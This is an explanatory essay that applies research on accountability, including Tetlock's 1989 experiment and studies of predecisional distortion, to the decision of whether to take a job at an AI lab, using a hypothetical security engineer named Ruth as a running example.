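# Writing Out One's Reasons Before Joining an AI Lab: What Research on Accountability Supports

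## Accountability, AI labs and the difference between reasoning and justifying

AI labs are companies that develop the most capable artificial intelligence models, and the best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Some people who take jobs at these labs write out their reasons and publish them, usually after accepting. Psychologists have spent about four decades studying a closely related subject, accountability, which concerns how people think when they expect to have to explain themselves to somebody. Their results give a reason to write earlier. People tend to look at more sides of a question when they have not yet taken a position and expect to answer to an audience whose opinion they cannot guess. Once they have taken a position, they tend to look for arguments that they were right.

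### Why joining an AI lab is a contested choice

Unlike most people starting a new job, those who join AI labs sometimes publish a moral defence of their decision. They do so because a fair number of thoughtful people, including some who work at the labs, believe the labs are putting everyone in danger.

The careers-advice organisation behind 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) last revised that guide substantially in August 2024. Its recommendation was "it's complicated". ("Frontier AI company" is its term for an AI lab. In 2024 it counted OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic as the leaders, while a more recent page, 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*, gives OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI as examples, so membership of the group shifts.)

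The case against joining is that the labs are trying to build very powerful general-purpose AI, competition pushes them to move fast, and nobody has yet worked out how to do it safely. Nearly every job at a lab, whether in research, sales or fundraising, speeds up the work and leaves the rest of the world less time to prepare. One of these companies might eventually build a system that causes human extinction or a comparably final catastrophe. Its staff would have helped build that system, and people who never agreed to the risk would bear it. Some critics conclude that nobody should do work that accelerates AI until there is a plan for making it safe.

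On the other hand, much of the work that might prevent a catastrophe happens inside the labs, including alignment research (getting AI systems to do what people intend), protecting trained models from theft, and writing the rules for when a model is safe enough to release. Staff have stronger models, more computing power and better-informed colleagues than outsiders do. 80,000 Hours argues that someone in one of these roles can reduce risk even if the company as a whole is making things worse. A careful lab might also lead its competitors to be more careful. After Anthropic adopted a policy in 2023 that tied its development of AI to safety measures, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced similar ones.

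A person could accept nearly all the facts on both sides and still not know what to do, because the answer depends on how large the two effects are for a particular job at a particular company. People often avoid this question by saying that somebody else would take the job anyway. 80,000 Hours considers this argument weak. An offer is some evidence that the applicant would do the work better than the next candidate, so if the work is harmful, accepting could increase the harm.

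Asking people who already work at the labs will not settle the question either, because they disagree. In November 2026, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cited more than two dozen sources for the claim that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. The sources are anonymous and Mills doesn't count how many hold each view, so the report is good evidence of disagreement but gives little indication of which view is more common. Some worried employees also choose to stay. Nolan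 (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported that when a researcher resigned from Anthropic that September with a warning about catastrophe, senior colleagues who stayed publicly endorsed the warning.

So an applicant has to form a judgment, and does so under pressure. The pay is high and often rewards people for staying. The job carries prestige. New colleagues may talk a person out of old worries with good arguments, or simply by not sharing the worries. 80,000 Hours lists all of these as things that make it harder to think objectively about the risks. (The pressure can run the other way too. Somebody whose friends all despise AI labs has a reason to turn down a job that might have done some good.)

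### Accountability before and after a decision

*Shamed If You Do, Shamed If You Do Not* (Schori-Eyal, Sobol-Sarag and colleagues, 2022) describes accountability, in the psychologists' sense, as the expectation, spoken or unspoken, that one may have to justify one's beliefs, feelings or actions to others. A poor answer can bring anything from a scornful look to the loss of a livelihood.

Accountability covers many situations, and they don't all affect people in the same way. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers (2011) ask who must answer to whom, for what, under which ground rules and with what consequences. Somebody thinking of joining a lab could answer to a sister, a former supervisor, the hiring manager or several thousand strangers on a forum. People can feel accountable simply because someone is watching or because others can trace an act back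 to them. They also feel accountable when they expect to give reasons, or when someone will assess them and the result will matter. Gill, Lerner and Meosky (2016) take this list from an earlier research review in *Reimagining accountability in K–12 education*. Writing out why one wants a job mostly involves giving reasons, though signing the document also makes the writer traceable.

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) insist in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* that having to justify a view is also different from merely passing it on. Defending an opinion to a listener who may know more is different from informing one who knows nothing about the subject, and expecting to inform has worsened a common bias that accountability reduces. An applicant who explains an AI lab to an uncle who has never heard of one is probably not accountable in the sense that matters.

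In pre-decisional accountability, a person knows before taking a position that they will have to justify it, and prepares to do so. In post-decisional accountability, a person has to justify a position they have already taken. An audience is called unknown when the writer cannot predict its opinion on the question, even if the writer knows who the readers are.

Suppose Ruth, a security engineer, is talking to an AI lab about a job protecting its models from theft. A month before she accepts the offer, she writes a page on whether to take it. She plans to give it to a former colleague whose judgment she trusts and whose opinion of AI labs she has never heard. She writes that a stolen model could do great harm and that few people can do this work. Then she tries to imagine what the colleague will ask, and adds that better security might let the lab release stronger models sooner, that she can't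 tell which effect is larger, and that the job would double her salary.

A week after accepting, Ruth writes the page again for the same colleague. She has given notice at her old job and told her parents, but she has learned nothing new about the lab. She had admitted that her work might bring releases forward. Now she leaves out the salary and writes that the lab would release the models anyway and had better do it securely.

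Everything on the later page may be true, and the point about releasing models anyway may even be a good one, but Ruth went looking for it after accepting the job. A strong objection could have changed her decision before she accepted, but afterwards it could mostly just embarrass her, unless it led her to quit before she started.

Tetlock and colleagues name and explain what Ruth did on each occasion. They assume that people avoid mental effort when they can. If Ruth had known before deciding that her colleague loathed AI labs, the easiest course would have been to drift towards that opinion, which they call conformity. Because she didn't know, she had to think of the objections a reasonable person might raise, which they call preemptive self-criticism. Once she had accepted the job, changing her mind would have looked like a lack of conviction, so she put her effort into finding reasons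 why she was right and her critics were wrong. They call this defensive bolstering. People can also mix these responses. For example, a writer who doesn't know the audience's opinion might guess at it, move towards that guess, and still think the question through.

Ruth knew on both occasions that she would have to explain herself. Tetlock and colleagues tested their account in an experiment, which broadly supported it. The participants who would have to explain themselves to a listener also knew this before giving any opinion, but some wrote down their thoughts before committing themselves and others did so after. Resolving in January to publish one's reasons in June is therefore not much of a safeguard if one also waits until June to write down one's thinking.

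### Most accountability does not improve judgment

Philip Tetlock, the University of Pennsylvania psychologist behind much of this research, said in a 2017 interview with the journalist Julie Beck that "only quite specialized, carefully crafted forms of accountability" make people more self-critical and more resistant to bias. Most forms, he said, do nothing good for judgment and choice (Beck, *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*). His view therefore doesn't support the conclusion that an applicant should simply answer to more people.

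Tetlock named three conditions for the kind of accountability that helps. People must expect to answer to an audience they respect, they must not know its views, and they must feel no pressure to justify what they have already said or done. He called this combination "predecisional accountability to an unknown audience".

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the field in an article with 190 references, asking when accountability weakens a bias, when it has no effect and when it makes the bias worse. They returned to the question four years later in *Bridging Individual, Interpersonal, and Institutional Approaches to Judgment and Decision Making* (Lerner and Tetlock, 2003), where they considered two seemingly straightforward answers, found both inadequate and proposed a framework with several factors instead.

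The usual post announcing a move to an AI lab meets these conditions poorly. The writer has already accepted the job, which encourages bolstering. The writer also often knows the readers' views, since people who follow the subject closely tend to say what they think of the labs, and this encourages conformity. Tetlock described to Beck what he calls elastic-band shifts, in which people move toward their audience's views and return to their own once the audience has gone. An applicant who writes for friends hostile to the labs might fill a page with doubts and feel none of them a week later.

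Tetlock was also wary of applying this work outside the laboratory. In an experiment, the researcher controls who answers to whom and can say with some precision whether a participant is conforming, bolstering their own view or criticising it. Elsewhere, people answer to several audiences at once and these responses are harder to tell apart. Observers may disagree, for example, about whether someone is being rigid or principled. A reader therefore can't reliably tell from a single announcement which of these its author is doing.

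### Three documents that look alike

A decision memo is a dated document, written before a choice, that sets out the options, the reasons for and against each, and what would change the writer's mind. It can be hard to distinguish from a public announcement, since someone who has already accepted a job can also list pros and cons and admit to mixed feelings. There are also two kinds of decision memo, which accountability researchers treat very differently.

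If only the writer will see the memo, there is no accountability in the psychologists' sense, and their findings give almost no support for writing it. In the experiment by Tetlock and colleagues, participants who expected no listener wrote down thoughts of about the same complexity whether they did so before or after giving their opinions. Writing a private memo might still do some good in itself, since it could stop a person from forgetting an objection or preserve a record of what they believed at the time.

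The accountability findings favour a memo that other people will read before the writer chooses, provided that the writer respects the readers, can't predict their views and hasn't in practice already decided. Ruth's earlier page is a memo of this kind. Such a memo need not be public, and two readers may be enough. Publishing it later doesn't change what kind of memo it was, as long as the writer leaves the text alone. If Ruth tidied her page in the week after accepting, her readers would get a mixture of the reasons she had weighed and the reasons she had found since.

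A public announcement after accepting a job shows where the writer stands, gives critics something definite to answer, and may make it awkward to drop a commitment quietly. But it is weak evidence of how the writer decided, and it can't do much to improve a decision already made, although it might affect the later decision about whether to stay.

### What the experiments were about

The experiments concern policy opinions, legal cases and forecasts. Tetlock and colleagues asked 325 people for their views on affirmative action quotas, university tuition, a freeze on nuclear weapons and capital punishment, and gave them five minutes to write down their thoughts on each. In earlier experiments, Tetlock had participants weigh the evidence in a legal case and, with a co-author, had others predict how someone would behave. The participants gave up nothing for their opinions, and no salary depended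 on them.

Some later work studies choices closer in moral weight to an applicant's. Schori-Eyal and colleagues gave Israeli students written descriptions of possible attackers and asked whether to shoot. Students who expected to explain their answers to a researcher chose to shoot less often. But the choices were hypothetical, and caution is not the same as good judgment. A more cautious applicant might turn down a job that would have reduced the danger from AI.

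No published study seems to have tested whether accountability, such as writing for an unknown audience, improves decisions about joining an AI lab. Research that connects accountability with AI focuses on other groups. *Psychological pathways to responsible generative AI decision-making among teachers* (2026), for example, is about the use of AI tools in schools.

More specifically, the results may not carry over to bias that comes from self-interest. *Misplaced Intuitions in Interventions to Reduce Attractiveness-Based Discrimination* (2022) summarizes earlier research as showing that accountability reduces bias only if people feel it before they begin the task, and only if the bias comes from overlooking relevant information or not attending to how they are deciding. An applicant might well make that sort of mistake, but a person with a large offer also has a motive to reach one answer,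 and more careful attention may do little about a motive. *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias* (2025) reported that accountability failed to improve moral judgments that self-interest tends to distort, whether people were answerable for how they reached the judgment or for how it turned out. A doubled salary would produce that kind of bias, but the participants were judging moral character rather than choosing an employer, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit for someone like Ruth.

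## What the accountability experiments found

The theory behind most of this research comes from a 1985 essay by Tetlock. Psychologists who studied judgment usually gave one person a problem and looked for errors in how they handled the information. Tetlock thought this approach neglected the important fact that people outside the laboratory make up their minds knowing that somebody may ask them why. Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of the essay, describes his alternative as a view of the person as a politician. He assumed that people everywhere have to answer to others for what they do, and that they generally want to keep those people's approval and respect.

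Psychologists call this theory the social contingency model. *An accountability account* (Hall, Frink and Buckley, 2015) describes it as by far the most influential foundation for research on accountability.

### Three responses to the same pressure

Tetlock wanted the model to resolve an apparent contradiction in earlier findings. According to Tetlock and colleagues, accountable people in some experiments paid closer attention to evidence and made fewer well-known errors of judgment. In others, they held to their positions, and some put more money into a policy that was already failing. Negotiators who expected to justify a deal to the people they represented also found it harder to compromise, probably because they wanted to look strong.

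Tetlock's answer builds on the idea that people avoid mental effort. The easiest way for them to keep an audience's good opinion depends on whether they know the audience's views and whether they have already taken a position.

| Has the person taken a position? | Does the person know the audience's views? | Expected response |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Conformity: adopt a view the audience will like |
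| No | No | Preemptive self-criticism: look for objections a critic might raise |
| Yes | Either way | Defensive bolstering: collect reasons for having been right |

According to Hall and colleagues, people anticipate objections because they don't want to appear foolish or incompetent. On this account, better thinking is a by-product of that wish rather than of a desire for the truth, so one would expect less of it from someone who thinks the reader won't notice a bad argument.

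One would also expect less of it if the person finds another easy way out, such as taking a middling position that nobody will strongly object to. Tetlock and colleagues raised this possibility before running their 1989 experiment, and their results can be used to check it.

### Known and unknown audiences

Tetlock first separated the two kinds of audience in a 1983 study. Participants who expected to justify their views to someone they knew was liberal or conservative moved their stated opinions towards that person's, and their thinking became no more complex. Those who didn't know the person's politics kept their opinions and thought in more complex ways, apparently because they were trying to work out what a critic might say.

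In another of Tetlock's 1983 experiments, participants read the evidence in a murder trial and judged the case. Those who expected to justify their judgment remembered more of the evidence and, unlike other participants, didn't give extra weight to what they had read first. But according to Psych Safety, the benefit appeared only when people knew they were accountable before they saw the evidence. Those who found out afterward had presumably already formed an impression. If so, an applicant who reads about a lab for three months and then looks for somebody to answer to may have missed the most useful moment, even if they haven't decided yet.

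Tetlock also suggested a way to study, outside the laboratory, accountability to people whose views are unknown. Alexander George had proposed that advocates from different parts of an organisation hold a structured debate before its leaders decide, and that the leaders keep their views hidden, which prevents advisers from simply telling them what they want to hear.

### The 1989 experiment

The best-documented test of the model is the 1989 experiment by Tetlock and colleagues, which varied the audience and the timing together.

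The researchers randomly assigned the 325 participants to eight groups of about 40. Participants wrote down their thoughts on the four policies and also rated each policy on three seven-point scales, from unfair to fair, foolish to wise, and bad to good. The tuition question concerned the University of California, which at the time charged fees but no tuition.

Two of the eight groups did not expect to explain their opinions to anyone. The researchers told them that their answers were untraceable and would be analysed at another institution. The other six groups expected to explain and justify their opinions to another participant in a taped conversation. Two of these six learned nothing about the other participant's politics, two learned that the person was consistently liberal, and two learned that the person was consistently conservative. Within each pair, one group wrote down its thoughts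 before marking its opinions and the other did so afterwards.

Everyone who was going to face a listener got the same warning, so the experiment, unlike the murder trial study, did not compare people who learned of their accountability at different times.

The researchers also promised to keep the written thoughts confidential, even for people who expected a conversation, and said the listener would receive only the marked opinions. This makes the results more convincing in one respect, since people had little reason to perform for the listener in their notes. But the notes match Ruth's page less closely, because she meant to hand hers over. The experiment doesn't show whether she would have written more or less honestly if she had kept the page and only talked to her colleague about it.

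### How the researchers scored the thoughts

Integrative complexity is a score from 1 to 7 for the structure of a piece of reasoning. It combines differentiation (how many distinct sides of a question the writer considers) and integration (how well the writer connects them). Tetlock and colleagues illustrate it with participants' writing about capital punishment.

A text that scored 1 called the practice barbaric, said that civilised societies don't kill to avenge crimes, and wondered why some people had such trouble understanding this. The author of a text that scored 3 was in two minds. Some crimes seemed to demand the ultimate penalty, but courts make mistakes and might execute an innocent person. This writer recognises two considerations and leaves them side by side. In a text that scored 5, the writer explained that victims and criminals see the matter differently and that leniency is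 sometimes justified, and then supported the death penalty only for especially vicious crimes where nobody doubts the person's guilt. Here the considerations limit one another. A score of 7 would require the writer to see complex trade-offs between values or complex relations between different ways of looking at the world. Nobody reached it. (Even numbers mark the steps in between.)

Complex reasoning can still lead to a definite conclusion, as it did for the person who scored 5. The score also doesn't depend on which side a person takes. "The labs are reckless and no decent person would work for them" and "the labs need good people and only a coward would stay away" would both score 1.

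Two people scored the texts and agreed closely (a correlation of 0.87). One of them knew the hypotheses, so the researchers used the other's score when the two disagreed. Tetlock has also applied the method to politicians, and he told Beck in an interview (Government Executive, 2017) that presidents score higher when their rhetoric is full of qualifiers such as "however" and "although". An applicant could therefore raise their score by adding qualifiers, without reconsidering anything.

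The researchers' other measure, the ratio balance index, only requires counting. Two judges who didn't know which group a text came from sorted the thoughts into liberal (L), conservative (C) and neutral (N). The index is the larger of the two political counts divided by the total:

balance = max(L, C) / (L + C + N)

Someone who lists three liberal thoughts, one conservative thought and one neutral thought scores 3/5, or 0.6. Five liberal thoughts would score 1, the most one-sided result possible. Neutral thoughts lower the index, so a person with two liberal thoughts and three neutral ones scores 0.4 and looks very balanced without mentioning any opposing argument.

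Texts with higher complexity scores tended to have lower balance scores (the average correlation was −0.80), so when the two measures agree, the second adds only a little evidence to the first.

### What people wrote before and after taking a position

These are the averages across the four issues. A higher complexity score means more complex thoughts, and a higher balance score means more one-sided thoughts.

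| Expected listener | Complexity, written before opinion | Complexity, written after opinion | Balance, written before opinion | Balance, written after opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one | 1.56 | 1.64 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 0.74 | 0.90 |

Among people who wrote before taking a position, those who expected a listener with unknown views scored 2.05, and those who expected no listener scored 1.56. The first group also scored higher than every other group in the experiment. The difference was statistically significant on three of the four issues and went in the same direction on the fourth, tuition.

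The effect reversed among people who wrote a few minutes later, after taking a position. Those who expected a listener with unknown views scored 1.39 for complexity of thinking, lower than the 1.64 of those who expected no listener.

Tetlock and colleagues had expected that taking a position would simplify people's thinking a little even without a listener, because people like to feel consistent in private too. The scores for people who expected no listener, 1.56 and 1.64, do not show this effect. (One sentence in the article reverses these two figures, but its table and other comparisons match the order here.) Thinking became simpler only when people had taken a position and expected to defend it to somebody.

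People made only a small commitment, by ticking some boxes on a form that a stranger would see. They surely already had opinions about capital punishment, but those who wrote their thoughts before ticking the boxes still produced more complex ones for an unknown listener. That is mildly encouraging for an applicant who already leans one way, but less so for one who has told a recruiter "yes, probably", since that may well commit a person more than a tick on a form.

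Most participants leaned liberal. People who wrote after marking their opinions listed an average of 2.16 liberal thoughts per issue, compared with 1.72 for those who wrote before. They also listed slightly fewer conservative thoughts (0.67 against 0.77), but chance could easily explain that difference. So people who had taken a position bolstered it mostly by adding reasons on their own side, and there is little sign that they dropped reasons on the other. Ruth did the same when she found a new argument about the lab releasing its models anyway. She also left out her doubts, but these counts don't clearly show participants doing that.

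(Even people who expected no listener listed more liberal thoughts after marking their opinions, 2.26 against 1.75. Taking a position may therefore affect which reasons come to mind without making the reasoning simpler.)

The balance scores support the model less clearly. People who expected an unknown listener scored 0.75 if they wrote their thoughts before taking a position and 0.88 if they wrote them afterwards, as the model would predict. But people who wrote afterwards and expected no listener scored 0.86, so expecting the unknown listener made almost no difference at that point. Among those who wrote afterwards, only people expecting a liberal listener had significantly more one-sided thoughts than people expecting no listener.

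People who wrote beforehand for a conservative were as balanced as those who wrote for a stranger of unknown views (0.74 and 0.75). These mostly liberal participants probably prepared for the conversation by thinking of conservative arguments, which evened out their lists. Their stated opinions also shifted towards the expected listener's. On a scale where 7 is the most liberal, people who wrote first averaged 4.80 when they expected no one, 4.37 when they expected a conservative and 5.49 when they expected a liberal. A balanced list of pros and cons can therefore come from someone whose stated opinion is shifting towards the reader's.

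Participants who expected a listener with unknown views hadn't simply moved to the middle of the scale, since they averaged 4.68, close to the 4.80 of those who expected no listener.

People shifted towards the listener's view only in the half of the experiment where they wrote down their thoughts first. This surprised Tetlock and colleagues, who had thought of conformity as a quick, nearly automatic response that would appear whether or not people had time to think. When the researchers adjusted for the thoughts people had listed, the shift shrank a good deal but didn't disappear. Tetlock and colleagues concluded that participants had used the time to imagine how the listener saw the issue and had adopted some of that view.

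People who thought about a listener whose views they knew conformed more than people who just ticked the boxes, which complicates the advice to write early as a cure for social pressure. Conforming may not always have been bad, since trying to understand a critic is usually sensible and the critic is sometimes right. But an applicant who writes an early memo for friends with well-known views about AI labs could adopt those friends' opinion while sincerely believing it came from independent reasoning.

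All the complexity scores were low. Even the best group averaged 2.05 out of 7, about halfway between a text that sees one side and a text that sees two without connecting them. Measured against the differences between individuals, the effect was large. The published statistics imply a gap of about 0.9 standard deviations between people who wrote beforehand for an unknown listener and those who wrote beforehand for no one. Measured against what a hard decision requires, it was small. An applicant who went from ignoring the main objection to half-acknowledging it would have improved by about as much as these participants did, and would still have most of the work to do. (Five minutes is also not long. Perhaps people who spent a week on the question would gain more, but the experiment can't show that.)

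Personality made less difference than the researchers had expected. More dogmatic people wrote somewhat simpler thoughts overall, but they were no more likely to bolster a position after taking it. People who expected a listener were more nervous than those who didn't (4.30 against 3.11 on a seven-point scale) and more embarrassed, but they also had more fun.

### Complex thinking and correct thinking

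The 1989 results don't show that accountability made anyone's opinions better, because questions like capital punishment have no agreed correct answer. Someone who scored 1 might be right where someone who scored 5 is wrong. To test whether accountability improves opinions, researchers need a task with answers they can check.

In *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, Tetlock and Kim (1987) showed participants how real people had answered 16 questions on a personality test and asked them to predict how the same people had answered 16 more. One group stayed anonymous. Another learned, before seeing any of the answers, that they would have to justify their predictions. A third learned this only after seeing the first 16 answers.

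Compared with the anonymous group and the group that found out late, the group that knew from the start formed more complex impressions of the test-takers, predicted their answers more accurately and judged more realistically how often their own predictions were right. This is the strongest evidence here that accountability can improve judgment itself. Like the murder trial study, it suggests that people need to know about the accountability before they take in the evidence.

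The reduction in overconfidence may matter most for a decision about an AI lab, because so much of that decision is guesswork. Ruth can't know whether her work would bring releases forward by a month or not at all, but she can avoid being surer about it than she has reason to be. Tetlock and colleagues point out that accountability has reduced overconfidence, whereas raising the importance of a judgment has made it worse, so she can't count on the seriousness of the choice to keep her from being overconfident.

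Not every study found that accountability improved accuracy. In *The role of complex thought in clinical prediction*, Ruscio gave 112 people the kind of prediction problem that clinicians face. Accountability improved their confidence judgments under some conditions but was unrelated to their accuracy. Considering more information can also do harm, since accountable people sometimes give weight to irrelevant details (the dilution effect). A reasonable reading is that the right sort of accountability often makes people less overconfident and sometimes makes them more accurate, depending on the task. We don't know whether weighing up a job resembles the tasks where accountability helped.

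### The conditions under which accountability helps

In their 1999 review, Lerner and Tetlock concluded that people are most likely to think hard and self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to an audience whose views they don't know. They also need to believe that the audience cares about accuracy, is reasonably well informed, is more interested in how they reach a judgment than in which judgment they reach, and has a legitimate reason to ask.

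Most of these conditions make sense under the model. If the audience cares more about loyalty than accuracy, the easiest way to please it is to sound loyal. If it knows nothing about the subject, a bad argument is enough to satisfy it. And a person who thinks the question is none of the audience's business has little reason to work hard on the answer. Lerner and Tetlock's 2003 framework combines several such factors.

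The list combines results from many experiments, and some of its items have more support than others. The 1989 experiment varied only the listener's views and the time of writing. Its listener was another participant, with no special knowledge of nuclear weapons or university finance, and people still thought in more complex ways. So an applicant who can find a reader with most of these qualities probably shouldn't give up because one is missing.

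Hall and colleagues add that the effect depends on how accountable a person feels, whatever the formal arrangements. If the writer expects a reader to skim the page and say "looks great", that reader would help very little, even if they could ask hard questions and formally met the conditions on the list.

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt raises a more serious worry when he asks what chance open-minded thinking has if people want or need to reach a particular conclusion. City Ethics' *Summer Reading*, which discusses Haidt's book *The Righteous Mind*, gives a shorter version of the list and notes that Tetlock's studies involved no self-interest or strong emotion. The point about emotion seems overstated, since people do feel strongly about capital punishment and affirmative action. The point about self-interest is right, because only the tuition question in the 1989 experiment could have affected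 participants' own finances, and even there their answers changed nothing.

### Later reviews and replications

Much of the evidence so far comes from Tetlock and his collaborators. For a long time, few researchers studied accountability. Hall and colleagues report that a 1998 review of accountability in organisations found fewer than 50 references to the subject in management and psychology, about half of them from five researchers and their colleagues.

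Aleksovska and colleagues (2019) later screened 6,559 records for *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* and included 266 experiments from 211 articles published between 1970 and 2016. They sorted the findings into effects on decision-making, effects on behaviour, effects on outcomes, and the effects of particular features of accountability. They found that accountability has many desirable effects on how individuals decide and behave.

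That sounds more encouraging than Tetlock's remark that most forms of accountability do nothing good for judgment, but they could both be true. Researchers tend to test arrangements they have some reason to think will work, while employers and governments set up accountability for all sorts of reasons, including having somebody to blame. Many experiments can therefore find good results even if few arrangements elsewhere improve judgment.

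The review is also a summary of other people's findings, so its size doesn't show how large the typical effect is. *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes*, a 2022 article that draws on the review, reports that about 83% of the experiments took place in a laboratory and 73% used students. It also reports that the effect researchers found most often was that accountable people took longer to decide. Taking longer is probably a good sign, but a person can also spend the extra time looking for reasons to do what they already wanted.

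The 2022 article also reports a new experiment, modelled on Tetlock's murder trial study but using a regulatory case with incomplete and conflicting information. Participants included professional regulators and students. Regulators who expected to explain their judgment took more time over it, remembered the information more accurately and did not give too much weight to whatever they had read last. This is useful support because different researchers ran the experiment and regulators make judgments for a living. But the task was artificial, and the regulators had no personal stake in the answer.

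An undergraduate thesis, *The Effect of Accountability on Dialectical and Elaborative Complexity* (Ploger, 2018), matched the unknown-listener part of the 1989 experiment more closely but had a different result. Ploger asked 185 students for their views on abortion, immigration, climate change and gun ownership. Some were anonymous, and others expected to explain their views to a person whose opinions they didn't know. The accountable students' statements were not significantly more complex than the anonymous students' (p = 0.324).

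This was student work, but with 185 participants it should have clearly shown an effect as large as the one in 1989. There are two reasons for caution. Ploger scored the statements in which students gave their views, whereas Tetlock and colleagues scored private notes that people made before giving any. Also, significantly more of the accountable students dropped out, so those who remained may have differed from the anonymous group from the start, which could have hidden a real effect or made a small one look smaller.

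Some participants dropped out, apparently because they preferred saying nothing to explaining themselves to a stranger. An applicant can also choose not to explain their reasons, and nobody would notice.

No meta-analysis (a study that pools results from earlier experiments) seems to have estimated the effect of an unknown audience on people who have not yet taken a position. The closest is *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (2022), which pooled nine experiments on whether people do better when judged on their methods or on their results, and found no overall difference.

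*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, a 2017 study of forecasting, points out that earlier experiments mostly took place in a single session, which left people little opportunity to learn or adjust. This also limits how well almost all of this research applies to a decision people make over weeks. Ruth has a month, in which she could show her colleague a draft, hear an objection she hadn't thought of, go back to the lab with a question and change her mind twice.

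## Writing before the decision is made

A month for reflection will help Ruth only if she hasn't made up her mind before it starts, and she may not be able to tell whether she has. Drifting most of the way towards yes is harder to notice than signing a contract, and someone who has done it will usually say, sincerely, that they're still thinking about it.

People also reach a view sooner than they expect. *People use less information than they think to make up their minds* reports seven studies, with more than 2,000 participants, which found that people expect to examine more evidence before reaching a conclusion than they actually do. They imagine gathering the facts first and judging them at the end, but they start judging at the first fact. An applicant who plans to talk to a lab for a few weeks and then decide may well have a view by the end of the first call.

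### Knowing about the readers before seeing the evidence

In the murder-trial study, Tetlock gave some participants the evidence against the defendant first and others the evidence in the defendant's favour first. Telling participants that they would have to justify their verdict stopped them from giving too much weight to whatever came first, but only if they were told before they started reading.

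Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability: A Social Magnifier of the Dilution Effect*, write that when people are told in advance that they will have to justify their judgment, they go through the evidence with particular care and pay special attention to whatever doesn't fit. People told after they have read the evidence can still think hard, but only about what they remember, and they may have skimmed past the details that didn't fit.

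Tetlock's 1985 essay study had a similar design and supports the same point. Participants read an essay about affirmative action and judged what its writer really believed. Some learned that the writer had chosen which side to argue, and others that the side had been assigned. An assigned essay reveals little about its writer's opinions, but people tend to take it at face value, an error psychologists call overattribution. Participants who knew before reading that they would have to justify their impressions made more allowance for the assignment. Those who found out after reading did no better than those who never expected to explain themselves.

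An applicant faces much the same problem on a recruiting call. The lab's representative may believe what they say about its caution, but their job includes presenting the lab well.

The essay result has limits. In *Judgeability Concerns* (1999), Corneille, Leyens and colleagues told 80 Belgian students that a researcher had instructed someone to write an essay against euthanasia or against closing coal mines, but didn't show them the essay. Students who expected to justify their answers to a research director made less extreme guesses about the writer's real opinion. In further studies, where students read the essay, expecting to justify their answers was not enough by itself to remove the error. Corneille and colleagues think that people hold back a judgment when they feel they have no right to make it, and reading an essay may make them feel more entitled to judge its writer. A day of friendly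 interviews could likewise make an applicant feel more entitled to judge a lab.

Lassiter, Munhall and colleagues (2001), in *Accountability and the Camera Perspective Bias in Videotaped Confessions*, found a bias that early accountability didn't reduce. They showed 63 students a re-enacted police interrogation that ended in a disputed confession. For some, the camera focused on the suspect, and for others it showed the suspect and the detective equally. Before the viewing, the researchers told about half of the students that they would have to explain their conclusions to a local judge, and these students believed it enough to write down the appointment. They processed the tape more carefully, but the camera angle still affected whether they thought the suspect had confessed freely.

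Careful thought doesn't correct a bias that the thinker can't see. Most of what an applicant learns during a hiring process comes from the lab and from people who chose to work there and stayed. Talking to somebody who left or who turned down the same job might change that, but promising to explain oneself to a good reader won't.

Even with these limits, the studies support finding a reader earlier than most people would think to. Tetlock and Kim also compared people who learned of their accountability before seeing the evidence with people who learned of it afterwards, and again only the early group benefited. So an applicant should ideally find a reader before gathering information about the lab. By the time an offer arrives, much of the benefit has probably gone. Ruth wrote her first page a month before she accepted, which was far better than a week after, but she had already been talking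 to the lab. She could have written to her former colleague before the first call to say she was about to look into a job and would send two pages in March on whether to take it.

She should also have asked the colleague to keep any opinion of AI labs private until then. In *Predecisional distortion of evidence as a consequence of real-time audit review* (Wilks, 2002), auditors judged whether a company could stay in business. Those who learned a senior partner's view before going through the evidence tended to interpret it as supporting that view.

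Nobody comes to this decision with as few preconceptions as the participants brought to the murder trial. A security engineer has probably read about AI labs for years and already has opinions about them. The closest she can come to the participants' position is to arrange for someone to read her reasons before she looks at more evidence. The experiments don't show how much of the benefit remains when she has already formed opinions.

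Early readers can also make people take too much into account. Tetlock and Boettger asked some of their 160 students to predict another student's grades. Students who were told that he studied 31 hours a week, or only 3, made fairly strong predictions. Adding that he played tennis a few times a month, or that his friends thought him honest, pulled the predictions back towards the average, more so among students who expected to justify themselves. Those students used more of the information but were no better at telling which parts mattered. An applicant with a reader in mind could fill a page with the friendliness of the interviewers and the quality of the office. It would help to write down beforehand which facts ought to count.

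### Leaning towards an option

J. Edward Russo, a Cornell professor who studies decision-making, and several collaborators found that when people start to favour an option before making a choice, they read new information as more favourable to it than they otherwise would. This is called predecisional distortion.

In a typical experiment, participants learn about two options one fact at a time. After each fact, they rate which option it favours and say which option is now ahead. Their ratings of each new fact lean towards the option already ahead, which wouldn't happen if they read the facts evenly. *Predecisional Information Distortion* (DeKay, 2015), a review of about twenty years of this research, gives a clear example. When two apartments had the same newly renovated interior, people still read that information as favouring the apartment they already preferred.

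Russo, Medvec and Meloy (1996), in *The distortion of information during decisions*, found the effect both in people who began with a preference and in people who developed one while deciding. In both cases, it was larger than the distortion after the choice, when people were trying to feel comfortable with what they had chosen.

This finding is evidence against treating the time before a decision as neutral. It is compatible with the 1989 experiment, in which people wrote more complex thoughts before taking a position than after, because the two results use different measures. A person can mention both sides of a question and still rate each new fact as slightly more favorable to their preferred side than it is. A memo dated before the decision could therefore come from someone who had been leaning toward one option for weeks.

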